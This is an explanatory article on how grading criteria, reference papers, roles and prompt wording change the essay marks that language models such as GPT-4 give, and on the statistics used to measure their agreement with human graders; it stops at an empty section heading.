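# How grading criteria and reference material change the marks a language model gives, and how many papers it takes to show agreement with human graders

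## What is a language model doing when it grades, and how is agreement with human graders measured?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system built on a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing and then adjust it to follow instructions. To grade an essay, a teacher gives the model a prompt containing the essay and an instruction. The model's output contains a number, often with a few sentences of feedback, and the teacher takes that number as the mark.

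Automated essay scoring is more than fifty years old. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) describes how early programs such as Project Essay Grade predicted marks from surface features of the text, and how later ones learned to predict them from large collections of essays that people had already marked. Grading by prompt skips that training. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson), a working paper published by the English exam regulator Ofqual in January 2026, lists it as one of five routes to an automatic mark: a general-purpose model receives a mark scheme or an instruction, without having been trained on human-marked answers. The mark scheme is part of the input, not the model, so it has to be supplied again for each paper. This makes the method cheap and flexible, since the same model can mark both history and physics. However, the model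 has not been fitted to what a 5 or a 62 means in a particular department.

Universities have started to try such graders on coursework. *An LLM-Powered Assessment Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) For Higher Education* (2026) describes a system that looked up the relevant criteria, exemplar essays and instructors' comments to mark 701 essays from an undergraduate engineering course. Use in exams is more restricted. The GRE and TOEFL, two tests for university applicants, have long used automated scoring, but Ofqual does not allow an AI system to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates. Williamson sees more promise, for now, in using AI to check human marking. AI developers also use language models to score the open-ended answers of other AI systems. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 machine-written answers by comparing each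 with a reference answer, much as an examiner marks a script against a model answer.

### The parts of a grading prompt

A grading prompt needs only a task and a scale. Each row below adds one part to an invented prompt for grading a history essay.

| Part | Text that it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Task and scale | "Grade the essay below from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest)." |
| Role | "You are a university lecturer who marks second-year history essays." |
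| Grading criteria | "Assess argument, evidence and clarity. 1–2: little argument. 3–4: an argument with thin evidence. 5: a sound argument with adequate evidence. 6–7: an original argument with strong evidence." |
| Graded example | "A lecturer gave the following essay a 4: [text of the essay]." |
| Model answer | "The following is an ideal answer to the question: [text of the answer]." |
| Base rates | "In past years 10% of essays received a 3, 20% a 4, 40% a 5, 20% a 6 and 10% a 7." |
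| Output format | "Reply with one whole number and nothing else." |

Grading criteria, which teachers often call a rubric, can be full or condensed. Full criteria describe every level of performance, sometimes over several pages. Condensed criteria give only names or one line per level, as in the invented prompt.

A graded example (also called a reference paper) is a real piece of work with the mark a human gave it, so it provides some evidence of how strict the local markers are. A model answer shows what an ideal response contains, but it comes without a student's mark, so it doesn't show how many marks a half-right response should lose. Base rates, the expected distribution of marks, provide no information about the particular essay being graded.

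Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested three models on psychology work from three UK universities and used two further kinds of text in their prompts. One was a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle of the scale, with an instruction to use the full range where the evidence warrants it. The other was an instruction either to judge the work criterion by criterion or to choose a degree class first and then a mark within it. They fixed the wording and order of every part, so the 27 prompts differed only in which parts were present. They also sent each assignment in a separate request. Separate requests matter because in an ordinary chat, earlier essays and their marks stay in the model's input and can shift later marks.

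Corsi and colleagues deliberately left out graded examples. In their view, such examples turn a general-purpose model into a locally supervised scoring system, so a good result is evidence more about the examples than about the model. Williamson treats a prompt with a few marked examples as the same untrained approach as a prompt with none. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Marked examples don't change the model's parameters, but they do bring local marks into the procedure, so anyone who reports that a model grades well "without training" should report how many marked papers its prompt contained.

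The feedback a model gives with a mark is weak evidence of how it arrived at that mark. Mathew and colleagues found that essays a model praised more also tended to get higher scores from it. But Williamson cites a warning from researchers who used GPT-4 as a grader that its written rationales may be rationalisations of marks that other features of the text produced. Even developers cannot easily tell from the network how much weight a criterion received. Finding out whether a model applies criteria as the local graders do therefore requires comparing its marks with theirs.

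### Measures of agreement

Suppose that each of $n$ papers has a human mark $h_i$ and a machine mark $m_i$. The bias is the average difference between them:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

A negative bias means that the machine is harsher. Since errors in opposite directions cancel, researchers also report the typical size of an error, as the mean absolute error (MAE) or the root mean squared error (RMSE):

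$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|m_i - h_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Both are measured in marks, so an error of 0.8 is large on a seven-point scale but small on a hundred-point one. RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging. One paper that is ten marks out adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred papers that are each one mark out.

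Exact agreement is the share of papers on which the two marks are identical. That is a severe test on a scale of 0 to 100, and Corsi and colleagues also count marks within three points of each other and marks in the same degree class. A different problem is that some agreement comes free. If two graders each give a 5 to 80% of papers, they will both give a 5 to about 64% of them even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

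$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the exact agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Kappa makes no distinction between a 5 against a 6 and a 1 against a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual headline figure in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

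$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of papers to which the machine gave mark $i$ and the human mark $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The denominator grows with the spread of the marks, so a grader whose typical error is the same in both classes will get a higher QWK on a class of very mixed ability than on a uniform one. This makes QWK figures from different courses hard to compare.

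Correlations measure whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the mean marks. It reaches 1 when the marks lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on the order in which each grader places the papers. Neither one registers a grader who is uniformly harsh. The intraclass correlation (ICC) does, at least in the version that most of the marking studies here use. It is the share of all the variation in marks that comes from real differences between papers:

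$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{papers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{papers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator is the variation between harsh and lenient graders, and the residual is whatever remains.

*Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (Lundgren, 2024) separates measures of consensus (exact agreement and kappa) from measures of consistency (the two correlations). Meadows and Billington (2005) make the same division in a review of research on marking reliability. A grader can do well on either kind and fail on the other, as a small example shows.

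### Ten essays and a machine that always gives 5

If ten essays have human marks of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and a machine gives every essay a 5, both means are 5 and the bias is zero. The machine matches the human mark on four of the ten essays, so exact agreement is 40%. But chance agreement is also 40%, because a grader who always gives 5 will match a human who gives 5 to 40% of essays that often, whatever the essays contain. $P_o$ and $P_e$ are therefore both 0.4, and kappa is 0. The absolute errors add up to 8, so the MAE is 0.8. The correlation is undefined because the machine's marks do not vary, which makes the formula divide by zero.

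For contrast, take a second machine that always gives one mark less than the human.

| Measure | Always gives 5 | Always one mark below the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean mark (human mean 5) | 5 | 4 |
| Bias | 0 | −1 |
| Exact agreement | 40% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.25 |
| QWK | 0 | 0.71 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | undefined | 1 |
| ICC | 0 | 0.73 |
| MAE | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| RMSE | 1.10 | 1.00 |

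The machine that always gives 5 has the better mean, exact agreement, kappa and MAE, but it is useless because it gives the best and worst essays the same mark. The other machine never agrees exactly with the human, but adding one mark to each of its marks would make it perfect. No such adjustment can fix the machine that always gives 5, because its marks contain no information about the essays.

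So matching means do not show agreement. Lundgren's data include a real case, though a less extreme one than the invented example. With grading criteria in the prompt, GPT-4 gave sixty essays a mean of 5.03 on a seven-point scale, close to the human mean of 4.95, but kappa was only 0.16. High correlation is not enough either. Of the 54 models that Han and colleagues tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 of those also matched the kappa among the human annotators, within the margin the researchers allowed. A report of a machine's marks needs at least the bias, a measure of error size, and a measure that falls to zero when the marks carry no information.

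The level of agreement that counts as good enough is set by convention. A widely used scale calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The labels are the same whatever the marks are used for. As Williamson notes, the guidelines of ETS, the American testing organisation, set no general threshold and leave test designers to justify one for each use.

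### How well human graders agree

A kappa of 0.5 between a model and a human grader is poor if two humans reach 0.9 on the same papers, but very good if they reach only 0.3. Researchers have long known that human graders disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites experiments by Starch and Elliott in 1912 and 1913, in which teachers grading identical exam papers gave marks that ranged over dozens of points.

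For UK psychology degrees, Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 for compulsory units, and lower ones for optional units. They also cite a study of university examination answers in which pairs of markers worked blind and their marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.72. If anything, these figures overstate how closely the markers agreed, because two markers' marks can correlate at 0.93 even when one consistently gives about five marks less than the other.

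Recent figures vary even more widely, probably in large part because the tasks differ. Three evaluators of Linux command-line examinations reached an ICC of 0.949 in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026). Two lecturers who marked fifty of the engineering essays reached a kappa of 0.63. Five markers of physics essays in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had an average Spearman correlation of 0.054 and an ICC of 0.035, so they barely agreed on which essays were better. Their marks differed by 6.84 on average. A gap of that size would scramble the order of papers of similar quality but largely preserve the order of papers spread over sixty marks, so part of such a low correlation could come from the papers rather than the markers.

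Shared criteria do not guarantee that human graders will agree. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, asked 28 people to each grade 40 introductory Java assignments with the same rubric. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of graders. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, but alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. The researchers also included one assignment twice, and of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same grades both times. Gibbs (2024), in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement*, reports similar disagreement in his own studies of final-year projects, where different markers gave most reports marks one or two degree classes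 apart.

The largest body of data comes from school examinations, where examiners are trained and supervised. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 session of GCSEs and A levels, the exams that pupils in England usually take at about 16 and 18. Exam boards monitor their examiners by giving them answers that senior examiners have already marked. Rhead and colleagues used the differences between the two marks to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would give. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade no more than one away from the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. The measure is strict in one respect,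 because an essay may deserve more than one legitimate mark and the boards record only one. It could also be too generous, because the boards choose the test answers, and easy ones would raise the figures.

Comparing a machine with such benchmarks takes some care. Each assignment in the study by Corsi and colleagues had a single agreed mark, so the human benchmark had to come from other people's studies of other papers. In the physics study, the machine's target was the average of five markers. An average is steadier than any one marker, so a machine can agree with it more closely than two humans agree with each other without being a better grader than either. The errors may also differ in kind. According to the ETS guidelines quoted by Williamson, disagreement between two people reflects their individual quirks, while disagreement between a machine and a person can also include a systematic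 difference. A harsh model affects every paper it marks, which may be many more than the one pile a harsh examiner would mark.

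## What did a pilot with three papers suggest, and what did sixty essays show?

In 2024 Lundgren, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, tested how GPT-4 marked the same master's essays under four different prompts. GPT-4 was the strongest model OpenAI offered to the public at the time of the tests. According to the forum post *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, it was removed from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the date when programmers would lose access to GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment on the same model, so its marks are a poor guide to what current models do. The study is still useful because only the prompt changed between runs, and because Lundgren published his three-paper pilot alongside the main results, which were less encouraging than the pilot's.

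### The pilot

The three papers, A, B and C, came from a course on international administration and policy. Each was about 3,500 words long and examined interventions by international institutions in a developing country. Lundgren submitted each paper to ChatGPT with a basic request for a grade from 1 to 7, then with grading criteria added, then with a reference paper and its mark instead, and finally with both. He did no statistical analysis, but the mean absolute errors in the last column are calculated from his marks.

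| Grader | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 5 | 4 | 7 | – |
| GPT-4, basic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4, criteria | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4, reference paper | 5.5 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, criteria and reference paper | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1.00 |

Lundgren's impressions were preliminary, and he warned that "N is very low". GPT-4 might broadly agree with the human grader, since its average marks ranked the papers in the same order. It seemed to avoid low and high marks, since it was too generous to papers A and B and too harsh on C. More specific prompts also seemed able to bring its marks closer to the human ones, and he singled out the reference paper.

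The apparent benefit of the reference paper comes almost entirely from paper B. With the reference paper in the prompt, the total error over the three papers fell from 4 marks to 1.5, and B accounts for 2 of the 2.5 marks gained. Paper A accounts for the other half mark, and C got a 6 under every prompt. The 4 that GPT-4 gave B with the reference paper is also the only one of the twelve machine marks that equals the human mark. Had it given B a 5, the average error per paper would have been 0.83 instead of 0.50.

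Lundgren does not report what mark the pilot's reference paper received. This matters because GPT-4 marked two of the three papers too high, so anything that lowered its marks would have helped, including a reference paper with a low mark.

More detail did not steadily improve the marks either. Adding the criteria to the reference paper doubled the error from 0.50 to 1.00, the same error as giving every paper a 5. The evidence that GPT-4 ranks the papers as the human did is also weak. Averaged over the four prompts, its marks are 5.75 for A, 5.25 for B and 6 for C, which matches the human order, but only the prompt with the reference paper alone produced that order without ties. Over the two prompts without a reference paper, the averages are 5.75, 6 and 6, so B, the paper the human ranked lowest, ties for first.

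The impression that GPT-4 avoids extreme marks has the best support. Eleven of its twelve marks differ from the human mark in the direction this would predict, and the twelfth matches the human mark exactly.

### The main study

For the main study Lundgren used sixty essays from a master's course in political science, taught in 2022 and 2023. Students had to analyse the effect of a policy, agreement or intervention on a country that the course assigned to them. Teachers had marked the essays from 1 to 7 and justified each mark in writing. GPT-4 graded every essay once under each prompt, separately from the others, which gave 240 machine marks. The prompts were these:

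- **Basic.** GPT-4 was to act as "a teaching assistant grading a student paper" and "provide the numerical grade (nothing else)".
- **Criteria.** The same, with a full matrix that describes each mark from 1 to 7 under five headings: clarity and structure, analysis, integration of literature, empirical rigour, and quality of writing.
- **References.** The basic prompt with two reference papers, one with a 4 and one with a 7, and an instruction to grade by "calibrating against the quality of the reference papers".
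- **Everything.** The matrix and both reference papers, plus base rates ("Grades should average around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5") and encouragement to use low and high grades.

| Grader | Mean | Standard deviation | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.95 | 1.47 | – | – | – | – |
| Basic | 5.60 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
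| Criteria | 5.03 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| References | 5.30 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Everything | 5.17 | 0.81 | 27% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The criteria moved the mean from 5.60 almost exactly to the human 4.95. On the measures that Lundgren reports, though, agreement on individual essays did not improve. Exact agreement fell from 21 essays to 15, kappa slipped slightly, and the two correlations hardly moved. (With sixty essays all of these figures are imprecise, and small differences between them mean little.)

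The spread of the marks helps explain how the mean could improve so much on its own. If GPT-4 gave only whole marks, a mean of 5.03 and a standard deviation of 0.45 are possible only if at least 48 of the sixty essays got a 5. With the criteria in the prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like a machine that always gives 5, and any ability to tell essays apart could show in the marks of at most twelve essays. Under the basic prompt, at least 56 essays got a 5 or a 6.

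Lundgren did not report RMSE or QWK, but both follow approximately from his table. If $b$ is the bias, $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and machine marks, and $r$ is Pearson's correlation, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s_h^2 + s_m^2 - 2\,r\,s_h s_m \qquad \text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_h s_m}{b^2 + s_h^2 + s_m^2}$$

| Grader | Bias | RMSE | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | +0.65 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
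| Criteria | +0.08 | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| References | +0.35 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| Everything | +0.22 | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| A machine that always gives 5 | +0.05 | 1.47 | 0 |

The criteria lowered the RMSE a little, but a teacher could have had the same benefit without them. Subtracting 0.65 from every mark given under the basic prompt would have brought its RMSE down to 1.41. Giving every essay a 5 would have done better than two of the prompts, and the best prompt beat it by less than a tenth of a mark.

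The row for the reference papers has the lowest kappa and the lowest Spearman correlation but the highest Pearson correlation, 0.43. Lundgren does not comment on the gap. One possible cause is a very weak essay or two, because marks far from the average affect Pearson's correlation much more than Spearman's. A single essay to which both graders gave a 1 would supply more than half of the covariance behind a correlation of 0.43. One of the two correlations could also be a misprint. The RMSE and QWK in this row depend on the 0.43, so they are only as reliable as it is. Either way, the reference papers did not produce the clear improvement seen in the pilot. They may have helped GPT-4 spot a few extreme essays, but there is little sign that they helped it rank the rest.

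The pilot's impression about extreme marks held up. GPT-4's marks had between 31% and 55% of the spread of the human marks. Lundgren calls this risk-averse and connects it with the "polite" or "optimistic" traits that other researchers have attributed to such models. There is also a statistical explanation. For a grader whose marks correlate with the human marks at only 0.31, the spread that minimises squared error is 0.31 times the human spread, or 0.46. GPT-4's spread under the criteria was 0.45, and stretching those marks to the human spread would have raised the RMSE from 1.40 to about 1.73. Nothing shows that GPT-4 made such a calculation, but the arithmetic does mean that the main defect under this prompt was too little information in the marks about which essays the teachers preferred, rather than compression.

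*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, on fifty first-year bioscience essays, with one human marker per essay and four prompting conditions. Both models still compressed the marks in all four conditions, and on individual criteria the spread of their marks was only 28% to 76% of the human spread.

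### Did GPT-4 ignore the criteria?

Lundgren concluded that GPT-4 mostly assesses generic features of an essay, such as the quality of its language, and does not adapt to the detailed criteria in the prompt. He called this perhaps his most troublesome finding. He worried that when an essay handles its evidence creatively but is clumsily written, a teacher might reward the creativity, while GPT-4 would probably overlook it.

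If he is right, we would expect the correlations under the basic and criteria prompts to be nearly identical, as they are. If GPT-4 forms the same general impression of an essay whatever the prompt contains, and the criteria change only how it turns that impression into a number, then adding criteria would lower the marks together without bringing their order any closer to the teachers'.

However, the criteria clearly affected the marks. The mean fell by 0.57, more than four standard errors, and the spread shrank by about a quarter. Agreement with the teachers did not change, but GPT-4 may have re-ranked the essays according to the matrix in a way that matched the teachers no better than its first ranking did, perhaps because the teachers themselves did not follow the matrix closely. The correlation between GPT-4's own marks under the two prompts would help to show whether it did, but Lundgren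 does not report it. He also did not measure the essays' language quality, so his data contain no direct evidence that language drove the marks.

The human marks are another weak point. Each essay had only one, so nobody knows how well two teachers would have agreed. Lundgren acknowledges this and allows that two humans might have done no better. Noise in the human marks seems unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, though. If two teachers' marks would correlate at $\rho$, a grader who judged every essay perfectly would still correlate with one of those teachers at only about $\sqrt{\rho}$. At 0.47, the bottom of the range that Corsi and colleagues cite for compulsory psychology units, the perfect grader's correlation would be 0.69. Noise alone would reduce it to 0.30 only if the two teachers' marks correlated at 0.09. But noise could easily hide a modest improvement from one prompt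 to the next.

Random variation in GPT-4's marks matters too, because it graded each essay only once per prompt. When Kay and colleagues had their two models mark fifteen essays five times with an identical prompt, the overall marks typically varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points out of 100. Variation of that size can change the grade only of essays near the border between two grades, but the difference between 35% and 25% exact agreement is only six of the sixty essays.

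The matrix may have given GPT-4 little help in telling grades apart. Its descriptions for grades 1 and 2 are identical under all five headings. That flaw can't explain much, since the marks under this prompt clustered at 5 and the teachers gave plenty of marks above that. The wording at the top of the scale is a more likely problem. The analysis in a paper is "good" at 5, "very strong" at 6 and "outstanding" at 7, and a teacher learns where those boundaries lie by marking many papers. Kay and colleagues suspect that progressions like this contribute to compression in their own data. They propose, but did not test, a rubric with objectively distinct descriptions for each level.

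Lundgren also gave GPT-4 no rule for combining the five headings into one grade. He asked for only the number, so the model could not work through the headings in writing first. A grader that has to produce a single number immediately may well rely on a general impression, even if it could apply the criteria one at a time.

Experiments that alter the essays give more direct evidence of what changes a model's marks. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) changed one feature at a time in essays by learners of English and had several models mark both versions. GPT-4 Turbo marked 1,100 TOEFL essays on a scale of 1 to 5, without graded examples, and the average changes were as follows.

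| Change to the essay | Change in GPT-4 Turbo's mark |
| --- | --- |
| Correct spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.92 |
| Misspell 30% of the words in half of the sentences | −0.80 |
| Rewrite with richer vocabulary and more complex sentences | +0.66 |
| Rewrite with simpler vocabulary and sentences | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences across the whole essay | −0.29 |

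This supports Lundgren's reading in one respect. Shuffling all the sentences wrecks an argument, yet it lowered the score by less than a third of a mark, while correcting the errors raised it by almost a whole mark. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the corrected and richer versions that it then marked, so it may have favoured its own prose. But that can't explain the penalty for misspellings, because a separate program inserted them.

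Wang and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion. Older neural scorers trained on marked essays lost at most 0.06 when sentences were shuffled across the essay, so structure had at least some effect on GPT-4 Turbo's marks. Accuracy and range of language are also explicit criteria in English tests, so a model that rewards them there is following the rubric. In a political science essay, rewarding them would be a fault if it left too little weight for the analysis. The experiment did not test content, because the researchers could not change an essay's content without also changing its language.

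*Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, 2024) found a similar pattern when it compared language models with 37 teachers on German student essays, using ten separate criteria. The GPT models agreed with the teachers most on the language-related criteria and needed more refinement in judging content quality.

In Corsi and colleagues' study of psychology assignments, measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variance in the averaged marks of three models but only 11.1% of the variance in human marks. Part of that gap is statistical, because averaging smooths out each model's quirks, and a single human mark contains noise that no feature of the text could predict. Still, the figure for each model alone was at least 32%. It is also harder to explain statistically why complex sentences were associated with higher machine marks but had no detectable relationship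 with human marks.

So Lundgren was probably right that language strongly affects the marks a model gives, but his data are not enough to support his stronger claim that GPT-4 does not adapt to grading criteria.

The "everything" prompt adds little evidence because it makes several changes at once. It adds the matrix, the base rates and encouragement to use extreme grades to the references prompt, and Lundgren had no prompt with only one of the last two. The base rates he supplied were nearly identical to the actual human distribution, yet the standard deviation of GPT-4's marks reached only 0.81, compared with the 1.5 given in the prompt and 0.77 with the reference papers alone. GPT-4 received one essay at a time, without the marks it had already given, so it could not check their spread.

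## How far do role, scale and wording move the marks?

Lundgren's prompts differed by whole rubrics and papers, but much smaller edits to a prompt also change the marks. In *The Art of Crafting Prompts for Essay Grading with ChatGPT*, Kim had ChatGPT grade 2,687 school essays using fifteen prompts, most only a sentence or two long. The results appeared on 3 June 2024 on the blog of the C.A.R.E.S. Lab at the Harvard Graduate School of Education.

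Kim didn't name the model version in that post. She used GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 in *How to Grade Essays with ChatGPT*, published five days earlier, and again in *Fine-Tuning ChatGPT for Essay Grading* that November, so the marks almost certainly come from some version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model was weaker than Lundgren's GPT-4 and is now several generations old. Its harshness is only of historical interest, but the experiment still shows how many ways a prompt can change a mark.

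### Fifteen prompts, one set of essays

American pupils, mostly aged about 9 to 13, wrote the essays on whether their school should allow iPads. Seven research assistants marked the essays from 1 to 7 and settled the final marks by consensus (Kim, Mozer and colleagues, 2025, *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning*).

In the table, R² is the square of Pearson's correlation with the human marks. The last column, calculated from Kim's figures, gives the RMSE that would remain if a teacher added the same number to every machine mark to make the machine and human means equal.

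| Prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | R² | RMSE | RMSE after matching means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human marks | 4.03 | 1.13 | – | – | – |
| Out of 5 (× 1.4) | 1.96 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 2.28 | 0.95 |
| Out of 7 | 2.02 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 2.21 | 0.92 |
| Out of 10 (× 0.7) | 1.75 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.45 | 0.91 |
| Role: elementary-school grader | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| Role: college grader | 2.41 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.85 | 0.89 |
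| Role: graduate-school grader | 2.34 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Names: structure, content, argument, writing | 1.90 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| Names: grammar, coherence, organization, relevance | 2.03 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 2.23 | 0.96 |
| Names: ideas, organization, language | 1.99 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| Output: a single number | 2.65 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.69 | 0.97 |
| Output: JSON (a data format for programs) | 2.79 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.55 | 0.93 |
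| Output: "Very Poor" to "Excellent" | 2.21 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Three criteria with definitions | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 2.26 | 1.16 |
| The same, with seven graded examples | 2.23 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| The same, with an instruction to consider both | 3.42 | 1.49 | 0.35 | 1.37 | 1.23 |

Every prompt produced marks below the human average. The best RMSE was 1.20, worse than the 1.13 from giving every essay the human mean. Conventional statistical models that Kim, Mozer and colleagues trained on features of the essays reached an R² of 0.71 to 0.73, so noise in the human marks cannot be the main reason for the high RMSE.

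The role had a large effect on the mean mark. Telling the model that it graded elementary-school pupils raised the mean by 1.21 marks over the plain seven-point prompt, while a graduate-school role raised it by 0.32. This makes sense if the role sets the standard the model applies, since an essay that is decent for a ten-year-old would be poor for a graduate student. Naming criteria without defining them barely changed the mean, which stayed within 0.12 marks of the plain prompt's whichever names Kim used.

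The effect of scale is less clear. Kim thought that wider scales bring the marks closer to human judgments, and R² rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The ten-point scale also looks the harshest when marks are converted to a seven-point scale by multiplication, but this method gives the lowest marks different values. A 1 on the five-point scale is multiplied by 1.4 and becomes 1.4, while a 1 on the ten-point scale is multiplied by 0.7 and becomes 0.7. If we instead match the ends of each scale to 1 and 7, the means for the five-, seven- and ten-point scales become about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.0, and the ten-point scale no longer looks the harshest.

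Kim describes the added instruction in the last row as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but she only told the model to consider the criteria and the examples and then present a numeric score. Adding that sentence raised the mean by more than a mark. The model also gave 30 essays an impossible 8 on the seven-point scale, and it gave only 40 essays a 3, compared with 1,093 that got a 2 and 904 that got a 4. Of the 1,092 essays that the humans had marked 4, 444 got a 4 and 429 got a 2. Changing the 8s to 7s would lower the mean by only 0.01.

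### Moving the level and changing the order

The RMSE in the table depends on both the overall level of the model's marks and how closely they track the human marks. Switching from the plain seven-point prompt to the elementary-school role cut the RMSE from 2.21 to 1.20, but the correlation with the human marks rose only from 0.60 to 0.65. Adding two marks to every score under the plain prompt would have cut its RMSE to 0.92, lower than with the role, which suggests that the role mostly changed the overall level of the marks.

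Defining the criteria changed how the model judged the essays relative to one another. The prompt that asked for a single number and the one with three defined criteria are otherwise nearly identical, and their means differ by about half a mark, but the correlation fell from 0.57 with the single number to 0.36 with the defined criteria. Adding a constant to every mark could not have caused that drop, because it leaves the correlation unchanged. Even with the means matched, the marks under the defined criteria are slightly worse than giving every essay the same mark.

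These comparisons are fragile. In the blog experiment, R² rose from 0.13 with defined criteria to 0.21 with graded examples and 0.35 with the extra instruction. When Kim, Mozer and colleagues graded the same essays with GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 for their 2025 paper, the corresponding figures were 0.38, 0.17 and 0.16, so the examples appeared to lower R². The base prompt in their 2024 slides defines the same three criteria as the blog's prompt in almost the same words. It differs mainly in opening with the role of an expert grader for grades 4 to 7, putting the criteria before the task, and asking for "only" the numeric score. If the paper used that prompt and the blog used the same model, these small edits nearly tripled R² with defined criteria and reversed the conclusion about examples.

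### Strict and lenient graders in newer models

The marks newer models give still change with the role they are assigned. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), using two programming exams, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two people had marked every script, and their totals on the computer vision exam differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35.

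The "strict" prompt told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score, and to give no partial credit for code that does not run correctly. On the computer vision exam, this raised the MAE of GPT-5.5 from 2.43 to 4.43 and that of Claude Opus 5 from 3.54 to 5.17. The MAE reached at least 8 for 14 of the 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two of those 14 gave an average of 0.00 points out of 35, and a third gave 0.56.

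The two rules about credit mattered more than the harsh tone. When Habibullah and colleagues kept those rules and changed only the adjective, to "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", the MAE of the five models moved by about one to two points, in no consistent direction. One model told to be "fair" under the same two rules still gave almost no marks. A ban on partial credit contradicts a rubric that awards it, so adding the ban changes the criteria rather than the grader's manner.

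Whether a stricter or gentler role helps depends on whether the model already marks too generously or too harshly. On the machine learning exam, the strict prompt improved seven of the 17 open-weight models, because they had been marking too generously. A "lenient" role cut GPT-5.4's MAE from 4.69 to 2.69 on one exam and raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the other. Kim's elementary-school role probably looked good because GPT-3.5 marked harshly and the role made it less harsh.

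### Rewording that keeps the meaning

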